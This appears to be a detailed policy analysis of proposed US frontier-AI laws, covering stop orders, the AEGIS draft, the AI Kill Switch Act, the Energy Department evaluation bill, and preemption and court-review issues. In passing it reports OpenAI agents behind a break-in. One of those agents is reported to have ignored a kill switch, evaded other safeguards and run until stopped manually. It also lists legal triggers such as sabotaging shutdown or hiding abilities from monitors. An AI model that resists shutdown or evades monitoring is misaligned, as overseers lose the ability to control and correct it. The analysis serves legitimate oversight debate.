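1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
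2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, must share the evidence, and has to show that it supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making new findings.
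4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it for being arbitrary or unlawful.

An order could stop the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. A narrower order could, for example, allow only certain customers to use the model or require a particular safeguard. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so that a company couldn't evade them by making a close copy. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could get up to 10 years in prison.

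This procedure fixes several problems with the June order against Anthropic. The company would have received the government's reasons, the evidence and a list of conditions for lifting the restrictions. But it still might not have gotten a court to review the order, because the bill bars review of a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could restrict a model for six weeks and then let the order expire without defending it in court. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The bill does prevent the secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

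The stop order is also meant to be exclusive, so no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The aim is to keep agencies from using laws written for other purposes, but whether this limit applies depends on the reason for the restriction. An agency could say that it was acting to keep technology from a foreign military, not to prevent a catastrophe. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, which cited export-control law and did not explain the danger, might have been allowed on that basis. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

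### Replacing state laws or adding to them

The introduced bill would displace fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it would displace them permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. California's requirement that developers summarize their training data, which the June draft would have blocked, would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

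Under this wording, a state could argue that its existing law does not impose a "new" obligation, although the sponsors clearly intend to displace existing laws. The restriction also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk report from a company whose model fell just below the federal computing threshold, even though no federal law would require one.

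The timing also leaves a gap. The bill sets no delay for preemption, so California would have to stop enforcing its frontier law on the day the president signed the act. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system.

The sponsors' main argument is that companies need one clear standard. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, added in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. A single standard also has safety advantages, because one federal office could compare incidents at all the developers. But that office could collect every report even if states were free to ask for more. The case for a federal ceiling on state requirements therefore depends on how much state rules would cost the developers. The three existing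 state laws are similar to one another, so the stronger concern is what other states might add.

When the June draft appeared, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should protect at least as much as the state laws it preempts. By that measure, the July bill is stronger than California's law, which has a 15-day deadline for incident reports and no stop order. But a permanent ceiling would also block laws that states have not yet written, which nobody can compare with the federal standard.

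Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On November 19, she released an outline of a revised bill that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not released the bill text. The article describes only the change to preemption, so the July text remains the latest published version of the audits, stop orders and fines. It is unclear whether Obernolte will support a federal floor.

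A federal floor would need a rule for comparing state laws with the federal one. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours, a stricter deadline than the federal one, but set a maximum fine of $100,000, much lower than the federal maximum. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, the state could keep its deadline and developers would face the higher federal fine. If courts compared the laws as a whole, the state might lose both its deadline and its fine.

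Lieu is writing his own "strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill," which would also set a minimum federal standard that states could exceed. He does not oppose preemption in principle. In December 2025, he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard, but he now says he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules.

### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

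Disagreements with Anthropic had already put a bill on catastrophic risks on hold in July, when Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly but opposed giving the Commerce Department broad, ongoing power to stop models through injunctions.

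The company's own draft, dated September 29, takes the same position. Politico covered it on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety plans and findings, protect whistleblowers, maintain strong security and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

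The draft turns a framework that Anthropic published in June into legal text. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework applied to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The research budget test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act places in its bottom tier.

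The two proposals differ most in how they treat evaluators and who can stop a model:

| | FRONTIER Act (July 22 text) | AEGIS draft (September 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced bill | Unintroduced draft |
| Evaluators | Need a Commerce Department license, which it can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Warning of imminent danger | To the secretary within 72 hours | To the department within 72 hours |
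| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
| State laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Blocks new substantive obligations | Overrides state rules |

AEGIS would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This rule would prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but, as with the White House Accord, an evaluator might still go easy on a client to keep its business. Congress could reduce that pressure by having the department assign evaluators to developers.

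Even after an evaluator's warning, the department could not suspend a model on its own authority. The commerce secretary would have to approve a request in writing, and officials would then take it to the district court. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also prohibit any other federal agency, department or officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

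Anthropic has an interest in this rule because the June order forced it to switch off two models without a hearing. The rule could also help other developers, who would know which agency to deal with and have less reason to fear that officials might use an unrelated law to pressure them. But the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security may learn of a threat first, and would then have to persuade the commerce secretary to act. If the secretary refused, perhaps because the developer was a political ally, no other agency could go to court instead. The rule also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security its own shutdown power, so Congress would have to change one of them to pass both.

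### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Under AEGIS, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two weeks. An outside evaluator finds that the model can break into practice versions of the computer systems that run electric utilities. Nobody has used the model against a real utility.

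The evaluator would first have to decide whether this amounts to an imminent risk under the draft. Cyberattacks are one of the listed dangers, but the evaluator would also need reasons to believe that a single real attack could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. An attack that cut power to several hospitals might meet the threshold. A hundred separate attacks costing $20 million each would not, although the total damage would be $2 billion.

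Imminence would be harder to show, because a model can have a dangerous ability without anyone being about to use it. The evaluator could cite the release date, criminal groups already attacking utilities, and tests in which the model's safeguards failed. The developer might reply that it had since improved the safeguards, or that only 20 approved companies would get access at first.

If the evaluator still believed the danger was imminent, it would have to notify the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Officials would have to decide whether they agreed, get the secretary's written approval and prepare evidence for the court. They might need experts to explain the tests and intelligence officers to describe the attackers, possibly in a closed hearing. The developer would probably bring its own experts.

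The judge would then decide whether to suspend the model. In an ordinary case, a party seeking a preliminary injunction usually has to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without one. If a judge applied a similar test here, a five percent chance of a deadly blackout might not justify a suspension, even though most people would consider that risk intolerable.

The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same threshold, but its definition of imminence may be easier to meet. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending," so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster could be further away. A secretary could argue that a model with these abilities that is sold to the public already presents a material risk, and could issue a provisional order without first convincing a judge.

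Judges can act quickly through temporary restraining orders and are better protected than the commerce secretary from pressure by the White House or the industry. But few judges have experience with AI testing, and the government would have to explain it to them in an emergency. One compromise would let the secretary stop a model for a few days while a court reviewed the evidence. This would avoid both the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review and the wait for a judge's decision under AEGIS.

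Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, criticized Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic replied that it had taken the figures from California law and that its draft left companies' legal liability intact. Both points are relevant, but the first is weaker than it sounds because California uses similar figures to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose. A company can describe how it would prevent a $1 billion attack without anyone proving that one is about to happen. AEGIS makes the figures part of what the government must prove in court before it can act.

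Victims of smaller incidents could still sue, but only after the harm had occurred, and they would face the problems of proof that make existing law hard to apply to AI agents.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* also notes that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

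Anthropic wrote in June that without "a strong federal law," states should keep their full authority to legislate. Its own draft, AEGIS, would override some state laws, so the company presumably considers the draft strong enough to replace them.

OpenAI also called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules on September 9, according to Reuters. Two of the leading developers have now publicly accepted that federal rules should be binding. This makes it harder for opponents to argue that regulation would be unworkable for the industry, but it does not settle who should be able to halt a model or which state laws should survive.

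AEGIS does not appear to have gained a sponsor. On November 5, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on November 18, does not include it in its list of frontier-safety proposals. Members of Congress could still copy parts of it into their own bills.

### Prospects in Congress

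The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package combining the bill with other AI bills.

If the act does not pass by January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to try again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote by extending debate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours and supports stronger AI regulation, thinks getting their support is probably possible. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, already want Congress to act.

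A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome, and Trump has resisted binding rules on the industry. An override would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. With a House majority of at least 259, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, expects that a bill able to win such large majorities today would have to be weak.

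Congress could also attach parts of the proposals to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin considers funding for the Commerce Department's testing center a good candidate and thinks mandatory incident reports might also attract large majorities. A compulsory stop order would be harder to attach because it is the part most likely to provoke a veto.

Democrats must also agree among themselves. Trahan and Lieu may offer competing bills, and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has a framework that would require incident reports, while Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead model testing and verification. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that there was still no clear consensus on the core of a bill.

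Even the choice of committee is in dispute. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint House and Senate committee, but on December 1 he lost his challenge to the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Schumer has not taken a position on the joint committee. A new committee could bring the competing bills together but would need time to hire staff and establish its authority.

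Preemption may be the hardest issue to settle. One of the main benefits of a federal statute for developers is that it would replace state laws, and they would lose much of that benefit if the statute set only a floor that states could exceed. A ceiling that barred stricter state laws would lose the support of Lieu and probably many other Democrats. Dropping the ceiling might win over Republicans such as Roy who want to protect state authority, but they would still have to accept new federal regulation of private companies.

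## A shutdown power for Homeland Security: the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the secretary of homeland security, instead of the commerce secretary, halt a frontier model. It would also make the largest developers maintain a way to switch off their models, which no federal law now requires. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the new members take office in January, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast.

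The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. These dates count against the concern, raised in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in.

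### The two coverage tests

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to outside customers and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

The revenue test may exempt new models, the ones officials know least about. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so neither earned anything in 2025. If "technology" in the bill means a particular model, neither could qualify before January 2027. The government could argue that the word means a company's whole line of models, but the text doesn't say so. The secretary could settle the question in the updated definitions that the bill calls for within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The FRONTIER Act would let officials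 only raise its thresholds, but this bill has no such limit.

### The off switch and the incident report

The secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The rules could also provide for milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

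The bill would require companies to maintain this ability but does not explicitly require them to practice using it, though CISA could require regular drills in its rules. Practice matters because an off switch can fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch," got past several other safeguards and kept running until someone stopped it manually.

Companies would have to report a covered incident to the secretary within 15 days of learning of it. California also allows 15 days, but New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency power, although the secretary could also act on other information, such as a complaint from a victim.

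### What would trigger an order

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if an AI system does one of the following:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
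- does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill defines escaping control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but it sets no minimum level of harm. A customer-service agent that granted unapproved refunds might qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so shutting down an entire model over a few refunds would probably be unlawful.

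The power is also narrow because the secretary has to wait for an incident. A test showing that a model could black out a city would not be enough. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act on an imminent risk, and the AEGIS draft would let a judge do so.

Some supporters describe the bill as if it covered risks too. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that the government could act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm." But the bill mentions a credible risk only in describing the measures companies should be able to take. The sponsors also say their bill addresses the problems that led the Commerce Department to use export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But there was no public evidence of a covered incident in that case, so the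 Homeland Security secretary probably could not have issued an order under the bill.

### Carrying out a shutdown

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to carry out a shutdown order themselves, because Homeland Security would get no direct access to their servers.

Ending customer access is the easiest part, and Anthropic did it within hours in June. Most customers reach a closed model over the internet, so the provider can stop answering their requests. Agents that depend on the model then stop too, because they need its output to choose each step. But programs that an agent has already started on other computers can keep running, and security staff might have to find and remove them one by one.

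Blocking customers' access may leave the model running inside the company, where employees often access it another way. To stop internal use, engineers would have to turn off the model on the company's servers. That could also disable tools that depend on it, possibly including tools that monitor other models. The bill does not limit a shutdown to customer use, so an order could presumably cover internal use of a model that the company also sells. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, which orders under the FRONTIER Act could do.

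Copies on other companies' servers are harder to control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to other developers' models from their own data centers. An order binds only the company that receives it, so a developer would need a contract or technical control that let it turn off those copies. A cloud company that earned enough from a model might meet the revenue test itself, and the secretary could then send it a separate order. Neither order would stop someone from running a stolen copy.

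The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify that it had, for example by inspecting the site. With the weights preserved, investigators could study the model and the company could restore it later.

A sudden shutdown can itself cause harm if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules. For an emergency order, however, the bill requires only that the action suit "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and does not mention the damage a shutdown might do.

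### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has a complete copy of the model. They can run it on their own machines with no connection to the developer, change it and pass it on. The developer can remove the files from its website and close its own online service, but it cannot find or disable the copies other people already have.

If CISA read the shutdown duty strictly, a company that had published the weights of a covered system could not comply, so the rules would amount to a ban on publishing them. CISA could avoid this by exempting open models, since the bill directs it to consider how companies make their weights available. It could also require companies to control only the versions they run themselves.

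An exemption for open models would leave the models that are hardest to control without an off switch, while a ban would deny future ones to people defending computer systems, such as the Hugging Face staff who used an open model to analyze the July attack. Lieu seems more concerned about closed models. In an August 6 interview quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

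### Tests and in-house models

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. This exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately try to make models deceive them or resist a shutdown, and a developer would otherwise have to report every test in which they succeeded.

But it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies once the behavior spreads beyond the test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that this part of the exclusion no longer covers a model that has escaped. The bill does not define "other structured testing," however, so a company could argue that its escaped model was still undergoing such testing. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

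The bill also excludes systems that a company does not offer to others. A developer would have no duty to maintain an off switch for a model it used only in-house, even if that model was its most capable and ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. Both exclusions are relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

### The case for and against Homeland Security

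CISA has relevant experience working with companies that run critical infrastructure, and it can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect dangerous software from their networks. It did so in December 2020, after hackers hid malicious code in a widely used program made by SolarWinds. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also part of Homeland Security, has issued emergency orders to private companies. In 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the TSA required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. If AI agents were breaking into computers, CISA could help the victims while making the developer stop the agents.

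But CISA does not specialize in testing frontier models, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Its experts can establish that an agent entered a network, but they are less prepared to judge whether a model concealed an "intention," which even AI researchers find difficult. The Commerce Department's testing center could help, but the bill only requires the Homeland Security secretary to consult the commerce secretary, not the center's scientists.

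Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use the power immediately to stop a break-in. He has a point, since officials would first have to learn of the incident, identify the model and consult two other officials. His objection applies less to making companies maintain an off switch, because they could use it themselves before calling the government.

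Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. This could happen, but the bill covers only the ability to stop a model and does not certify that the model is safe. Reason draws a comparison with commercial drones, which it says American approval rules held back. The comparison does not fit well, because companies would not need approval to release a model.

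The risk of misuse is more serious. The secretary works for the president and could issue an order without a judge's permission. The bill sets no expiration date for orders, and its broad definition of lost control would make it easier to find a pretext. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend any account the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Homeland Security also enforces immigration law, and it could use this ability without authorization for purposes that have little to do with runaway AI. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

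### Challenging an order in court

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would then have five days to decide. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as denied. The order would remain in force throughout.

The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill does not require it to ask the secretary first, so it could probably go to court on the first day and request a stay, which would suspend the order during the case. Judges would consider how likely the company was to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and the danger to other people. Companies usually cannot recover revenue lost because of a federal order, which would help show irreparable harm, but evidence of a continuing attack would weigh heavily against a stay.

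This is more review than Anthropic could get in June, because the bill does not exempt these orders from the ordinary law on arbitrary agency decisions. But appeals courts normally rely on the agency's written record rather than hear witnesses. A record that officials assemble overnight might be thin, and the bill does not require them to show the company their evidence.

The Constitution generally requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop mining that endangered the public. Mine operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. The Kill Switch Act has a similar five-day period but no comparable hearing requirement or time limit. A court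 would therefore be more likely to object to a shutdown that continued for months than to the first few days of one.

### Fines and the right to a jury

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the act, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. Ten days of defiance could cost $200 million. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, so that fine would equal a little over one day of its revenue. For a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, the same fine would equal 40 percent of the system's annual revenue.

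A very large developer might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The secretary could then refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge to order the company to obey. Executives who defied the judge could be jailed for contempt of court. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill itself contains no prison terms.

The fines could also conflict with the Seventh Amendment, which protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house proceedings to impose penalties for securities fraud. The Court reasoned that penalties meant to punish traditionally belong in courts with juries, and that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud. A shutdown order would be less vulnerable to this challenge because it resembles an injunction, which judges have historically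 issued without a jury.

On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld a different system of fines, used by the Federal Communications Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the securities regulator could collect its penalties immediately, for example by taking part of a person's wages. But a phone company fined by the Commission owes nothing until the Justice Department proves the case again in a jury trial. In that trial, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all," according to the opinion, as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2026).

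The Kill Switch Act does not specify which of these systems would apply. It allows the secretary to "assess" a penalty after a hearing but does not explain how the government would collect it or whether the company could first have a jury trial. The government could argue that no jury is needed because defying an AI shutdown order has no equivalent in traditional civil law. The Court accepted a similar argument in 1977, when it allowed an agency to impose workplace-safety fines without a jury, but in *Jarkesy* it warned courts to apply that exception with care. A developer would have good reason to raise the issue, since three days of maximum penalties under the bill would exceed the $57 million fine that AT&T challenged in court.

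Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that a company owes nothing until the government proves the violation to a jury. The Congressional Research Service suggests the law should also rule out interest or any other penalty for not paying before the trial. The government might then wait years for the money, and the Justice Department could decline to bring the case.

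## Government approval before deployment: the Energy Department bill and a new regulator

Under the FRONTIER Act, the AEGIS draft and the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could release a model unless the government acted to stop it. A licensing system would instead require the developer to show that the model is safe enough and get officials' approval before releasing it.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in the Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing program, but it does not require them to get anyone's approval. Reason (2025) nevertheless described it as a bill that would send information about new models to the Energy Department for "testing and approval."

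### What developers would have to hand over

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order and California's law. It has no revenue or spending test. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start such a training run. Anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system is also a covered developer.

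The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every covered developer would have to participate and, on request, provide what the program needed, which could include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the software through which people use it;
- details of its design and training.

The bill would ban a developer from deploying a system without meeting these duties. Deploying means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling a service or publishing the weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The same figure is the maximum for most violations of the FRONTIER Act. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or whether the company could have a hearing first.

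The program would offer classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get around a model's safeguards. Testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers loss of control, deception of the system's operators, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. No laboratory test could measure a model's effect on the labor market, because that effect depends on how many employers adopt the model and how they use it.

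The bill defines losing control about as broadly as the Kill Switch Act does, since its definition includes any behavior contrary to instructions. The breadth matters less here because the definition guides what testers look for and does not trigger a shutdown. The bill does not require developers to report incidents.

The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

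### Developers must take part but need not pass

The bill sets no minimum test score for models and gives the secretary no power to reject one. If a developer handed over everything the program requested and testers concluded that its model could help a novice attack a power grid, they would send the developer a formal report. The developer would have complied with the law and could release the model the next day. Officials could still pass the finding to an agency with other powers, such as the one that runs export controls.

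The bill therefore makes release conditional on taking part in the evaluation program, not on the system being safe. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise describes the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment. MIRI warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, so it had no reason to understate the bill's requirements.

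The secretary might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define "participate." Officials could decide that a developer has not participated until they finish testing its model, and the bill sets no deadline for that. They could also keep requesting material as long as the program needed it. A developer that released its model anyway would risk the daily fine and would have to persuade a court that the secretary had misread the act. Congress could prevent a long delay that ends without a decision by stating whether a developer has to wait for the results, and for how long.

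Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but predicts that mandatory disclosure backed by fines would turn into active regulation. MIRI expects much the same and welcomes it. MIRI values the bill for building knowledge that the government could act on later.

MIRI's main criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The ban on deployment does not cover internal use. But the duty to hand over material on request does not depend on deployment, so the secretary could probably demand information about a model that a company uses only internally. Officials would first have to learn that the model exists, and the developer would not have to tell them.

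### The bill's progress and a narrower House version

LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page from June 2026, shows no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year after introducing it, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported their argument that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. They were still promoting the original text, and no amended version or Senate successor appears to have replaced it by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

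In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the ATOMIC Act, which applies the same idea only to nuclear risks. The Energy Department's laboratories would test whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, deceives its users or loses its safeguards under attack. The bill would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to Jacobs's office (*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). It would also protect their trade secrets, which the Senate bill does not mention.

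Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News (2026) that the program was research and was "not putting guardrails on" AI. He also argued that testing the largest developers would effectively test smaller ones, because many smaller companies train their models on answers from larger companies' models. This is true for some abilities, but a model trained this way may lack the original's safeguards.

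In September, the senators with the most influence over an AI bill, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were considering a different approach. Under a "duty of care," the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that federal courts might have a role if the government wanted to block a release. Under that arrangement, developers could still release their products by default.

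### Why the Energy Department

The department owns 17 national laboratories, including the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The sponsors of a 2024 bill in Congress credited the department with 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, classified computing systems, and decades of leadership in building supercomputers. Many of its staff have security clearances and can check whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, which outside testers without access to the secret answer cannot do. The department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

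The laboratories also have experience with a problem that resembles AI testing. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so weapons scientists have to rely on simulations and partial experiments to judge whether the warheads still work. AI testers also cannot run the full experiment when they test whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But weapons scientists can check their simulations against well-established physics and the records of about 1,000 past explosions, and AI testers have nothing comparable.

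Contractors run most of the laboratories, so they can pay more than the federal salary scale allows. But S. 2938 provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News notes, and the tests would compete with the laboratories' existing work.

Legal limits may also make it hard to use the department's most qualified AI testers, who work at the NNSA. U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* restricts the NNSA's AI spending to nuclear security. Testing a model's knowledge of warheads would qualify, but testing whether it deceives its operators might not. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, the restriction does not apply to the rest of the department, and outside bodies can use NNSA resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work. The ATOMIC Act fits within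 the limit, but S. 2938 would need an exemption or have to rely on the department's other laboratories.

A more serious problem is that the department promotes AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, which brings together the laboratories, universities and private companies to use AI in science. The White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the mission, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright told lawmakers in April that the country was at risk "if we don't market it better," as FedScoop's *Energy secretary sees ‘growing’ opposition to AI as ‘very real’ risk* reported. An official who wants to improve AI's public image has a reason to play down an alarming test result. The department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and weapons work, while the commission's safety work went to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

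More recent proposals give the Energy Department a minor role. Trump's June order gave the classified tests to other agencies (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released the same week would have had the department help set up a shared testing facility, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

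### Proposals for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart would create a new expert agency instead of adding the work to an existing one. In their December 2026 essay, they borrow the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where shortcuts can deliver a product sooner but make every later feature harder to add. In their view, the government has built up a similar "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to technologies that Congress never had in mind.

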